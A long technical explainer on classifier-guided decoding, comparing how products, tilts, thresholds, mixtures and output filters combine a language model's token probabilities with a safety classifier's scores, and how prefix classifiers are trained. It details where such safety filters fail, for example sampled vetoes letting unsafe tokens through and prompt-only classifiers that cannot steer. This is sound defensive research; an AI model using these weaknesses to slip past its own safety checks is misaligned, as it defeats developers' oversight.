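# Multiplying a language model's probabilities by a safety classifier's scores during decoding

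## What it means to multiply a text generator by a safety classifier

Classifier-guided decoding steers a language model while it produces text. A second model scores how the text is likely to turn out, and the program that picks the words uses that score. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this technique among the methods that work while a model is running and need no retraining. In its multiplicative form, the program multiplies the probability that the language model gives each possible next word by a classifier's estimate that the finished answer will be safe. Words that lead towards unsafe text become rare, and under some settings impossible.

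The appeal of a safety classifier is mostly practical, because developers can use one without changing the model. The usual way to make a model safer is further training. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is expensive, can weaken the model's general abilities, and has to be repeated whenever the model or the objective changes. Besides multiplying the model's probabilities by the classifier's scores, developers could add the scores to the probabilities, or let the model finish and then check the answer. It isn't obvious whether multiplying protects better than either alternative, and much depends on how reliable the classifier's scores are.

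### Tokens, probabilities and scores

A language model, or generator, works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given a prompt and the text so far, the generator computes a logit, which can be any real number, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program then draws one token at random from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09.

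Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A temperature setting makes the distribution sharper or flatter before the draw.

A safety classifier takes a text and returns a number from 0 to 1, read as the probability that the text is safe. Many classifiers are themselves language models. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which the first token of the classifier's output is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the system applies softmax to the logits of those two words. A gap of 4.6 between the logits gives the higher-scoring word a probability of about 0.99. The operator then picks a threshold for the probability of "unsafe", above which the system treats a text as unsafe.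 Softmax never yields exactly 0 or 1, however wide the gap, so multiplying by the classifier's score can't completely veto a text.

This number describes a text as it stands, but during decoding the text is unfinished. The words "First, you will need" are harmless, but they could begin a recipe for bread or for a nerve agent. The method therefore needs a prefix score, which is the probability that the finished answer will be safe, given the prompt and the text so far. Einbinder and colleagues call this the value and define it by having the unmodified generator write the rest. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates risk instead of safety. The generator completes the answer many times from a given point, and a judge marks each completion as safe or unsafe. The share marked unsafe estimates the risk, and one minus that share estimates the prefix score.

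### The product as an application of Bayes' rule

Multiplying the two numbers may look like an engineer's improvisation, but it follows from elementary probability. Suppose one wanted to sample from the generator as it would behave if its answer were certain to end up safe. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the next token under that condition:

P(next token | text so far, safe) = P(next token | text so far) × P(safe | text so far and next token) ÷ P(safe | text so far)

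The vertical bar means "given". The generator supplies the first factor on the right. The second factor is the prefix score of the text with the candidate token attached, and the divisor is the prefix score of the text without it. The divisor is the same for every candidate, so the program can leave it out at first. It multiplies the two factors for each token, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. The sum is the normaliser, and the resulting distribution is the soft product. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) used this factorisation to control attributes such as formality and topic. They stress that the classifier has to predict whether the completed text will have the attribute, so they train it on fragments labelled by whether the whole passage had it. The equation above no longer holds if the classifier's score describes only the current fragment.

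A single step with two candidate tokens shows the arithmetic. Token U leads towards an unsafe answer and token S towards a safe one. The generator gives U a much higher probability.

| Token | Generator's probability | Prefix score | Product | Soft product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 8.3% |
| S | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 91.7% |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.108 | 100% |

The soft product reduces U's probability from 90% to 0.009/0.108, or about one in twelve. U can still be sampled, even though the classifier gives it a 99% chance of ending badly. The generator's odds are 9 to 1 for U and the classifier's are 99 to 1 for S, which combine to give only 11 to 1 for S. The classifier would have to score U at about 0.001 to bring its probability below 1%. Only the ratio between the scores matters, so if the classifier gave both tokens 0.01, rescaling would cancel the scores and return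 U to 90%.

How much the remaining 8.3% matters depends on how the program picks a token. Greedy decoding would pick S every time, so the soft product would act as a veto at this step. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) used greedy decoding in its main experiments. With top-p sampling, the result depends on whether truncation comes before or after the multiplication. If p is 0.9, truncating afterward keeps only S, because its 91.7% already reaches the limit. Truncating first keeps only U, since the generator gives it exactly 0.90, and then no score can move any probability to S. Liu and colleagues sensibly truncate first to stop implausible tokens from re-entering, and they set p at 0.9 in their toxicity experiments. With a generator this lopsided, that procedure would have removed S before the safety scores could favor it.

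### Why exact scores make the method exact

The normaliser in the table, 0.108, is the probability that the unmodified generator would end up with a safe answer from this point. It picks U nine times in ten and then ends safely once in a hundred, and it picks S one time in ten and then nearly always ends safely. The normaliser is therefore the prefix score of the text before either token is added. This holds at every step as long as the scores are exact. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, derive from the law of total probability that the average of the next scores, weighted by the generator's probabilities, equals the current score. Einbinder and colleagues express the same fact by saying that the exact score is a martingale under the unmodified generator, which means it may rise or fall at the next step but stays the same on average.

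From here it takes one line to show that multiplying token by token gives the right distribution over whole answers. Let G₁, G₂ and so on be the generator's probabilities for the successive tokens of an answer of n tokens. Let V₀ be the prefix score of the prompt alone, V₁ the score after the first token, and Vₙ the score of the finished answer. Since each step's normaliser is the previous score, the soft product gives the answer a probability of

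(G₁ × V₁/V₀) × (G₂ × V₂/V₁) × … × (Gₙ × Vₙ/Vₙ₋₁) = (G₁ × G₂ × … × Gₙ) × Vₙ/V₀

When the ratios for each token are multiplied together, every score between the first and the last appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels, leaving Vₙ/V₀. If a judge can settle whether a finished answer is safe, Vₙ is 1 or 0. Unsafe answers then have probability zero, and each safe answer has its original probability divided by V₀, the generator's overall chance of answering this prompt safely. This is the definition of P(answer | safe). The relative probabilities of safe answers don't change, so if the generator made one safe answer three times as likely as another, it still does. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove the more general result, in which the finished answer may have any score,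 not just 1 or 0.

Rejection sampling, a much cruder procedure, produces the same distribution. The generator writes a complete answer, and if the judge calls it unsafe, the answer is discarded and the generator tries again until one passes. Yang and Klein acknowledge this and object only that it can be very inefficient. Where the prefix score is 0.108, it would take about nine attempts on average. So with perfect scores, multiplication protects as well as an output filter with unlimited retries, and its only advantage is that it discards less text. Any safety advantage must come from something else, such as a limit on retries or a difference in how the two methods handle errors.

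The effect of the 8.3% chance of choosing U depends on where U falls in the answer. If U is an early token and its score of 0.01 is exact, one in a hundred of the continuations through U is safe. By the exactness result, the later multiplications will steer the text into those safe continuations whenever U is chosen, so no unsafe answer comes out. If U completes the answer, 0.01 is the classifier's score for the finished text, and no later step can correct the choice. About one time in twelve, the user will then receive text that the classifier scored as 99% likely to be unsafe.

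Exact scores are impractical to compute because each one requires summing over every possible continuation, so Zhao and colleagues learn approximations. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that the problem is hard even when the only condition is that the text end at a prescribed length. Suppose a generator first writes a string of random bits, each of which sets one variable of a logical formula to true or false. If the bits satisfy the formula, the text ends there; otherwise, the generator writes one more bit before ending. When the prescribed length is the number of variables, the probability that the text ends at that length is the share of settings that satisfy the formula. Anyone who could compute this probability exactly could therefore count the formula's solutions, a #P-hard problem for which nobody has a fast general method. This is a worst case, and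 exact scores may be easier to compute for a real generator answering a real prompt. Still, no fast method is known that works for every generator, and every working system multiplies by an estimate. Yang and Klein say they cannot guarantee that every output has the desired attribute, because their classifier is approximate and because they score only the 200 most likely tokens at each step to save computation.

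### Products, mixtures and the veto

Machine learning had a general theory of multiplying probability models well before anyone applied it to safety. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, contrasts two ways of combining several models of the same data. A mixture takes a weighted average of their distributions. A product of experts multiplies them at every point and divides by the total:

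P(text) = f₁(text) × f₂(text) × … ÷ (the same product summed over all possible texts)

A product of experts can be much sharper than any single expert, because each one need only constrain one aspect of the data, whereas a mixture can never be sharper than its sharpest member. In Hinton's language example, a sentence has to satisfy both an expert that enforces agreement of tenses and one that enforces agreement between subject and verb. A generator and a safety classifier fit this description well, since the generator constrains fluency and the classifier constrains safety. The classifier's scores don't sum to one over all texts, but this isn't a problem, since Hinton notes that an expert's output need not be a probability as long as it is positive.

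Hinton (2013), *Approximate inference in Energy-Based Models*, a set of lecture notes from a decade later, explains how a single expert's low score affects a mixture and a product differently. In a mixture, a new component can lower a point's probability only by taking a share of the total weight. Averaging the generator equally with a classifier that gives U zero probability still leaves U at 45%. In a product, any expert can rule out a point by giving it zero, because multiplying zero by the other experts' factors still gives zero. The notes therefore warn that a product must not contain overconfident experts, though vague ones do little damage because their product can still be sharp. In a safety system, an overconfident classifier can fail in two ways. It can let U through by being wrongly almost certain that U is safe, or it can give U all the probability by wrongly scoring S at zero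 while U scores 0.01.

A classifier score vetoes a token only if it is exactly 0, and softmax does not output exact zeros. A developer who wants a hard veto has to impose it separately, for instance by setting the factor to 0 when the score falls below a threshold. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms, which programs often do for numerical stability. A method that "adds a classifier's log-probability to the logits" is therefore still multiplying probabilities. Adding the scores themselves to the probabilities gives different results.

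Both kinds of sum appear in the method's history, which goes back about ten years. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) describes weighted decoding, in which the program adds weighted features of each candidate word to its log-probability. See and colleagues credit the technique to Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2017) and found that extreme weights produced nonsense. In *Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017), Li, Monroe and Jurafsky trained a model to predict a property of the finished text, such as its length, from an unfinished one, so the idea of a value is as old as weighted decoding. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) gives the Bayesian product for language models but applies it indirectly, by adjusting the generator's internal activations. In 2020 Krause and colleagues multiplied token probabilities directly,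 using a small language model as the classifier. In 2021 Yang and Klein introduced a classifier of future text, and Liu and colleagues replaced the classifier with the ratio between two language models, one trained on acceptable text and the other on toxic text. Since 2023 Mudgal and others have treated the prefix score as a value function, the reinforcement learning term for expected future reward, and Einbinder and colleagues (2026) apply that view to safety.

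A developer building such a system first has to choose a rule for combining the model's probabilities with the classifier's scores, because the rule determines what those scores have to mean. The developer then needs a way to score unfinished text, followed by a decoding procedure that stays close to the right distribution over whole answers even though the scores are estimates. The next step is to calibrate the classifier and set its exponent or threshold. Only then is the system defined well enough to guarantee anything about it. The last step is to test the system for lost fluency, needless refusals and resistance to attack.

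## Choosing the rule: multiply, add, threshold or filter

Every rule for combining a generator with a safety classifier uses two numbers for each candidate token: G, the generator's probability for the token, and V, the prefix score of the text with that token attached. In the earlier example, U had G = 0.90 and V = 0.01, and S had G = 0.10 and V = 0.99. Depending on the rule and its settings, U can end up with no probability or keep nearly all of its original probability.

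### Products, exponents and tilts

The soft product gives each token the probability

G × V ÷ Z

where Z is the normaliser. (In later formulas, Z is whatever sum makes the results add up to one.) In the example, this turns the generator's odds of 9 to 1 for U into 1 to 11, the 8.3% found earlier.

Developers who want the classifier to count for more can raise its score to a power a:

G × Vᵃ ÷ Z

Krause and colleagues use an exponent above 1 to push the text harder towards the desired class. With an exponent of 2, the ratio of the scores becomes 1 to 9,801 and U's share falls to 0.09%. An exponent of 0.5 weakens the classifier's effect and leaves U's share at 47.5%.

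With any exponent other than 1, the result is no longer P(answer | safe). Suppose the generator is equally likely to start an answer with token A or token B, and that answers starting with A end safely half the time while answers starting with B always do. A third of all safe answers then start with A, and the soft product gives A the same share. An exponent of 2 gives it a fifth. With exact scores, the soft product already yields only safe answers, so a larger exponent just makes some of them rarer than they should be. A larger exponent is easier to justify with estimated scores, because it can compensate for a classifier that understates the differences between tokens.

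Yang and Klein considered multiplying the classifier's logits by a constant, which is similar to raising its scores to a power. They call this trivial to do but decided against it because it departs from the Bayesian factorisation. On U and S, doubling the logits gives almost the same result as squaring the scores. The results differ for middling scores, since a score of 0.5 drops to 0.25 when squared but doesn't change when its logit is doubled.

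The exponential tilt uses the score itself as an exponent:

G × e^(λV) ÷ Z

Einbinder and colleagues explain that this formula gives the distribution that maximises the expected score minus 1/λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the generator. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, so the constant λ sets how much departure from the generator the developer will accept for a given gain in safety.

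The tilt multiplies the odds between two tokens by e raised to λ times the difference between their scores. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the odds can change by a factor of at most e^λ, and no finite λ can rule a token out completely. For λ = 2 the limit is about 7.4, which can't overturn odds of 9 to 1 even if the classifier scores U at 0 and S at 1. With the actual scores, U keeps 55.9%. Matching the soft product on this example takes a λ of about 4.7, and bringing U below 1% takes about 7. Einbinder and colleagues tried settings from 0.2 to 10 for one tilt-based method. In this example, those two values would leave U with 88% and 0.05% respectively.

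Raising the score V to the power a is the same as tilting by the score's logarithm, because Vᵃ equals e^(a × log V). As the score approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the penalty grows without limit. A plain tilt uses the score itself, which can't fall below zero, so it treats a score of 0 as only slightly worse than a score of 0.01.

### Adding logarithms is multiplying

Many published rules look additive only because they are written in log-probabilities or logits. Either can be used, because a token's logit equals its log-probability plus a constant that is the same for every candidate, and rescaling removes that constant. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) derives the multiplicative form of a method that adds the difference between two small models' logits to a large model's logits. The result is the large model's probability times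 a power of the ratio of the small models' probabilities.

A penalty on logits works in the same way. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Augmented Knowledge Fusion with Safety-Aware Decoding for Domain-Adaptive Question Answering*, subtract a penalty when a classifier's estimate crosses a threshold, and a learned mask determines which tokens it hits. Subtracting c from a logit gives

G × e^(−c) ÷ Z

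for the penalised token. A penalty of 5 on U alone would leave it with 5.7%, and a penalty of 10 with 0.04%. Only an infinite penalty is a veto. The mask matters, because subtracting the same amount from every logit changes nothing.

*Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) misstates the method of Liu and colleagues as a sum of probabilities, G + α × (P⁺ − P⁻), yet calls it a product of experts. Here P⁺ comes from a model of acceptable text and P⁻ from a model of toxic text. Suppose the acceptable-text model gives U 0.01 and S 0.99, the toxic model gives the reverse, and α is 1. The printed formula yields −0.08 for U and 1.08 for S, which aren't valid probabilities. Liu and colleagues do the same sum in logits, which yields 0.09% for U. An exponent of 2 gives the same result, because in this example the toxic model only repeats the evidence from the acceptable-text model.

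ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, is a more awkward case. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, give each of the k most likely tokens the score

model's output + w × reward

The greedy version picks the token with the highest score, and a stochastic version applies softmax to the scores and samples from the resulting distribution. The formula doesn't specify whether the "output" is a probability or a logarithm, and later authors disagree. Einbinder and colleagues read it as a probability. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, write it as a log-probability, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) adds the reward to raw logits.

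The two readings pick different tokens on U and S. With the prefix score as the reward and a weight of 1, adding the reward to the probabilities gives U 0.91 and S 1.09, so ARGS picks S. Adding it to the log-probabilities gives U −0.10 and S −1.31, so ARGS picks U. S wins once the weight exceeds 0.82 on the first reading and 2.24 on the second. In the stochastic version, the logarithmic reading makes ARGS an exponential tilt with λ = w at a temperature of 1, as the formulas of Rashid and colleagues show. The probability reading would be a strange design there, because even with no reward, softmax would shrink the generator's odds of 9 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1, and implausible tokens would appear often in the text. The logarithmic reading is therefore more plausible, at least for sampling.

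The limit of e^λ applies only to scores between 0 and 1. Khanov and colleagues take their rewards from a model trained on pairs of better and worse answers, which can output any real number. *CARE* (2025), a system for safer decoding, includes a version of ARGS that uses a guard model's logit for the word "safe", which is also unbounded. Because score ranges differ, a weight of 1 can have little effect with one classifier and overwhelm the language model's probabilities with another.

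### Adding and subtracting probabilities

Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, really do work with probabilities, and on purpose: their early experiments went better that way than with logits. Their system, DetoxiGen, uses a second language model that they trained only on toxic text. If T is the toxic model's probability for a token, its new value is

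G + α × (G − T)

The program raises negative values to 0, lowers values above 1 to 1, and then rescales. With the chosen α of 5, a token's probability becomes exactly 0 when T is at least 1.2 times G.

Under this condition, and at this setting, DetoxiGen can't remove any token to which the generator gives more than five sixths of the probability. U has a G of 0.90, so removing it would require a T of at least 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1. Even if the toxic model gives U 0.99 and S 0.01, U keeps 45%. Yet DetoxiGen removes a harmless word with a G of 0.010 if the toxic model gives it 0.012. The limit on removing likely tokens may matter little for ordinary text, where one token rarely has that much of the probability. When Niu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 with 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52% to 11.5%, slightly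 below the 12.8% for the method of Liu and colleagues.

A mixture averages two distributions. The classifier's scores first have to become a distribution, so let C be a token's score divided by the sum of all the candidates' scores. The mixture gives

m × G + (1 − m) × C

with m between 0 and 1. In the example the scores already add up to one, and an equal mixture leaves U with 45.5%. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare such averages to a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one member to decide alone. Half the time the generator decides, and it picks U nine times in ten whatever the classifier's score. The other half would be worse with a real vocabulary. Most of its tens of thousands of tokens are perfectly safe and make no sense in context, so the classifier would be choosing almost at random.

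Taking the larger of two probabilities is also too permissive, since it leaves U with a probability of 47.6% in the example. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) offers this rule as a "union" operator for cases where approval by either model should be enough.

### What pooling theory adds

Statisticians studied these combinations long before language models existed, as ways to merge several people's probabilities into one. A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. A logarithmic pool multiplies them, each raised to a weight, with the weights adding to one. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains that in a linear pool, the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. If the members all give the same probability, the group's probability is the same too. The linear pool is the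 only rule with both properties when there are more than two possible outcomes.

A logarithmic pool also preserves unanimity, but its normaliser lets opinions about one outcome affect the pooled probabilities of the others. Its advantage is that it gives the same answer whether the members learn shared evidence before or after pooling. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that no other formula does this under certain regularity conditions.

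A logarithmic pool with equal weights leaves U with 23.2%, well above the soft product's 8.3%. The gap arises because the pool compromises between the generator's and the classifier's outputs, as if they were competing opinions about the next token. A prefix score instead gives the chance of safety if a certain token comes next, which makes it evidence about that token, or what statisticians call a likelihood. Dietrich and List give the standard formula for updating on evidence, which is to multiply by the likelihood and rescale. This is the soft product with both exponents at 1.

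Pooling suits systems where both inputs are next-token distributions. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attach a small safety-trained module to a base model and average the two sets of logits, with weights that add up to one. This is a logarithmic pool, and changing the weights makes the system more or less cautious without retraining.

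Low probabilities count for much more in a logarithmic pool than in a linear one. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) about a monster hiding under one of three beds, averaging the forecasts gives the third bed 49.98%. The logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%, because the very low probabilities that the forecasters gave the other beds sharply reduce those beds' shares. Because a logarithmic pool is a product, a single zero rules out an outcome, which it doesn't do in an average. Dietrich and List exclude zeros from logarithmic pooling because otherwise every outcome might get a zero from somebody, leaving nothing to rescale.

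### Thresholds and output filters

A hard threshold accepts that risk. It keeps a token only if its score reaches a cutoff c:

G ÷ Z if V ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

With c = 0.5, U has probability 0 and S has probability 1. Einbinder and colleagues show that, of all the distributions that exclude every token below the cutoff, this one is closest to the generator in KL divergence. A threshold removes unsafe tokens, whereas a tilt only makes them less likely. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for decoding in general. It describes a decoder as the solution to an optimisation problem in which a penalty term shapes the probabilities and a separate constraint fixes excluded tokens at zero. Some penalties, including one based on squared probabilities, produce zeros without that constraint, but a KL penalty doesn't.

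A threshold ignores differences between scores on the same side of the cutoff. If U's score rose from 0.49 to 0.51, its share would jump from 0% to 90% under the threshold, but only from 81.7% to 82.3% under the soft product. Under a threshold, a small classifier error can therefore have a large effect if it moves a score across the cutoff, and has no effect otherwise. Which rule does less harm depends on where a real classifier makes its mistakes, which is a question of calibration.

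An output filter applies the same test once, to the finished answer, and then releases the answer, retries or refuses. If U or S is the last token, a filter with a cutoff of 0.5 never releases U, but it discards nine drafts out of ten. If U comes early, a filter with an accurate judge and unlimited retries matches the exact soft product, so 8.3% of the released answers pass through U, and all of them are safe. A token threshold would block every answer that passes through U. Lowering the share of U from the soft product's 8.3% to the threshold's 0% makes answers safer if U is the last token, but if U comes early and the scores are exact, it only removes good answers.

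### When every candidate looks bad

If the text is already so unsafe that every candidate scores 0.01, the equal scores cancel in the soft product and the text continues as if there were no classifier. Exponents and tilts fail in the same way because they also multiply every candidate by the same factor, and ARGS fails because it adds the same amount to each. An equal mixture lowers U from 90% to 70%, but this serves no purpose, since it happens only because equal scores become an even split.

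These rules can only compare the candidates with one another. The soft product's normaliser, which is 0.01 here, still shows that the candidates score low overall. A program could check this number before dividing by it and stop if it is too low, which takes almost no extra computation. With exact scores, the normaliser equals the prefix score of the current text, so the check tests whether the answer is still worth continuing.

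A threshold of 0.5 has the opposite problem, since no candidate passes and Z is zero. In their theory, Einbinder and colleagues assume this never happens, which they consider a mild assumption if the cutoff isn't too high. Their program still needs a fallback, and there are three obvious choices. It can refuse to answer, delete some recent tokens and try another route (the rollback that *CARE* relies on), or take the least bad candidate, as Einbinder and colleagues do.

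Falling back on the highest-scoring candidate weakens the veto more than the formula implies. To avoid scoring the whole vocabulary, their program draws a batch of candidates from the generator and accepts the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest score. In the example, ten draws would all be U with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, and the program would then output U even though S was available. Reducing that chance to below 1% would take 44 draws. A veto implemented by sampling is therefore weakest when the generator most strongly prefers the unsafe token.

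Krause and colleagues avoid removing every token by making their filter relative. They rank the tokens by score and keep the highest-scoring ones until their total probability under the weighted product reaches a set minimum. They also keep any other token whose score is above a threshold. The remaining tokens are not guaranteed to be safe.

### Scale and running costs

Classifiers often rank texts well but give scores that are too high or too low overall. Suppose a classifier halves every score, so that U gets 0.005 and S gets 0.495. The soft product doesn't change, with or without an exponent, because the factor cancels. With a tilt of λ = 2, however, U's share rises from 55.9% to 77.2%. ARGS with a weight of 1 switches from S to U if it adds probabilities, and a threshold of 0.5 rejects both tokens. However, the soft product is sensitive to small errors near zero. If U's score rises from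 0.01 to 0.02, its share nearly doubles to 15.4%, while the tilt moves it only from 55.9% to 56.4%.

The rules also differ in how much scoring they need. An ordinary classifier must run once for each candidate token, and a typical vocabulary has more than 20,000 tokens, according to Krause and colleagues. They score the whole vocabulary with two parallel passes of a small language model, one conditioned on the desired class and one on the undesired class. This raised the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds with the largest GPT-2 model. Khanov and colleagues score only the k most likely tokens and found little difference between k = 10 and k = 40. An output filter needs only one score per finished answer, but Krishna and colleagues warn that the delay from a separate guard model can be prohibitive when users expect text to appear as it is generated.

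The table compares the rules on U and S, with "scale" meaning whether halving every score can change the result.

| Rule and setting | U's share | Can it reach zero? | Depends on scale? | Needs at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft product | 8.3% | Only if the score is exactly 0 | No | A score for every candidate |
| Exponent of 2 | 0.09% | Only if the score is exactly 0 | No | A score for every candidate |
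| Exponential tilt, λ = 2 | 55.9% | No | Yes | A score for every candidate |
| ARGS, greedy, adding probabilities, w = 1 | 0% (picks S) | Yes, for every token but the winner | Yes | Scores for the k likeliest tokens |
| Logit penalty of 5 on U | 5.7% | Only with an infinite penalty | Only through its trigger | A safety check and a mask of tokens to penalise |
| DetoxiGen, α = 5 | 45% | Yes, unless G is above 83% | Uses no score | A pass through a toxic model |
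| Equal mixture | 45.5% | Only if G and C are both 0 | No | A score for every candidate |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0% | Yes | Yes | A score for each candidate or draw, and a fallback |
| Output filter, cutoff of 0.5 | 0% if U ends the answer | Yes, for whole answers | Yes | One score per finished answer, and a retry or refusal |

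## Getting a safety score for unfinished text

Every combination rule needs a prefix score for each candidate token, but people and automated judges label finished answers. Running an ordinary moderation classifier on the unfinished text only measures whether that text is already unsafe.

How safe the text looks so far can differ widely from the chance that it will end safely. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, give the example "To build a bomb, first you must". No instructions have appeared yet, so a classifier that detects explicit violations may score it as safe, even if most continuations would be harmful. In a soft product, that classifier has almost no effect on most of the answer, because it gives every candidate about the same score and equal scores cancel. It affects the choice of word only when the next word would itself be harmful. By then the generator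 is partway through the instructions, and its other likely words may be just as harmful.

A score that predicts how the text will turn out can affect earlier word choices. In one of Yang and Klein's experiments, the program had to finish a couplet with a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. It could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable.

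A classifier that scores only the text so far can still be useful. If an answer counts as unsafe as soon as it contains an unsafe passage, a perfect detector could keep every answer safe by vetoing any token that would complete such a passage. Yang and Klein call such constraints "prefix-checkable". However, the output would differ from the generator's ordinary safe answers, because many answers would begin an unsafe passage and change direction only at its last word.

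### Training on finished answers

Yang and Klein give every fragment the label of the whole text, so a text of 20 tokens yields 20 training examples. A fragment that occurs in several texts may get conflicting labels. The classifier is trained with cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the prediction for a fragment equals the share of its labels that are positive. If the texts come from the generator itself, that share estimates the prefix score. For the couplets, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from their generator, GPT2-Medium.

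At run time, Yang and Klein run the classifier once for each of the 200 candidate tokens. They need only output probabilities from the generator. They can swap in another generator with the same tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses a small GPT-2 model that reads only from left to right, so the program can store the model's computations for the text so far and process one new token per candidate. A classifier that reads in both directions would have to reprocess the whole text each time. The training loss is the squared difference between the model's prediction for each opening fragment and the label of the full text. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) gives the weights used in this loss. Each fragment counts in proportion to its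 length, so the four fragments of a four-token text get weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

This weighting sensibly reduces the influence of early fragments, which reveal little about the ending. But because the weights within each text add up to one, it also gives the openings of short texts more weight than those of long texts. The first token gets a tenth of the weight in a four-token text but only 1/210 in a 20-token text, so when both texts start with the same token, the shorter one's label counts 21 times as much. If refusals are short and harmful answers are long, the classifier will overestimate how safe openings are.

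*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) uses the same labelling to train a language model with an added output that predicts, after every token, whether the full answer will be harmful. The training loss is the sum of the cross-entropy over all prefixes plus a multiple of the ordinary next-token loss, which stabilises training. The system stops the answer when the predicted probability of harm crosses a threshold, but one minus that probability would serve as a prefix score.

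They found that using the highest prediction so far, instead of the current one, improves performance. This suits stopping better than multiplying, because the maximum hides any later drop in risk. If the estimated risk has already peaked at 0.6, a candidate token that lowers it to 0.5 and one that lowers it to 0.1 both count as 0.6, so the product can't favor the token that turns the answer back towards safety.

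### Labels on early tokens

Kavumba and colleagues object that labels based on the finished answer mark generic openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever that answer is unsafe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two exchanges that share a harmless opening, but only one becomes harmful. Standard training pushes the predicted risk towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening.

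A risk score of 0.5 on harmless words is a nuisance in a system that stops answers, but it is correct for the soft product if the generator goes on to cause harm half the time. Scores can be wrong when the training answers end badly more or less often than the generator's own. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, generated their training answers with a model optimized only to be helpful. If this mismatch makes every candidate's score wrong by the same factor, the soft product doesn't change. It does change if unsafe training answers happen to start with "Sure" and safe ones with "I", because the classifier will then favor "I" whether or not that makes the generator safer.

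Cunningham and colleagues solve this problem for a classifier that decides when to stop generation. They weight each token's loss by e raised to its harm logit (divided by a temperature, which they set to 1), so a token with a logit of −5 gets about 1/148 the weight of a token with a logit of 0. Scoring the shared opening as harmless then adds very little to the loss. They also average the logits over 16 tokens so that a single spike doesn't trigger an alarm. Both changes make the output a worse prefix score, because the weighting means it no longer estimates how the answer will end, and the averaging makes it respond slowly to any one token.

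Kavumba and colleagues instead directly estimate how likely a prefix is to lead to a harmful answer. For each prefix, they sample 16 continuations, four from each of four language models, and have a judge score the completed answers. They then train a model to predict the average score, again with cross-entropy. With only 16 samples, the average is still a coarse estimate. A prefix with a 1% risk yields no harmful continuations 85% of the time, and a single harmful one raises the target to about 6%. The trained model can smooth out some of this noise by learning from many similar prefixes.

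In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) found a more serious failure. In their first training set, 97.8% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so a classifier could do well by looking only at the prompt. When they tested their classifier on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. They then trained it on 106,043 more answers, built around its errors, and averaged the weights of the two versions. About half of the new unsafe answers became harmful only partway through.

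Multiplying by a score that depends only on the prompt can't steer the text, because every candidate token gets the same factor. A threshold on that score would block either every token or none. Ordinary benchmarks can miss this flaw, so before using a classifier to steer text, a developer should test whether it scores safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt differently.

### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

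Krause and colleagues train the small language model that serves as their classifier on labelled text, with a code at the start of each example that marks its class. Its two passes, one with each code, give every token two probabilities. Suppose both codes fit the text so far equally well, and a token has a probability of 0.02 in non-toxic text and 0.08 in toxic text. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives it a score of

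0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2

The full formula uses the probability of the entire text so far under each code, so earlier tokens also affect the score. If the labels describe whole texts, the score for a prefix reflects how texts in the training set continue, which may differ from how the generator would continue.

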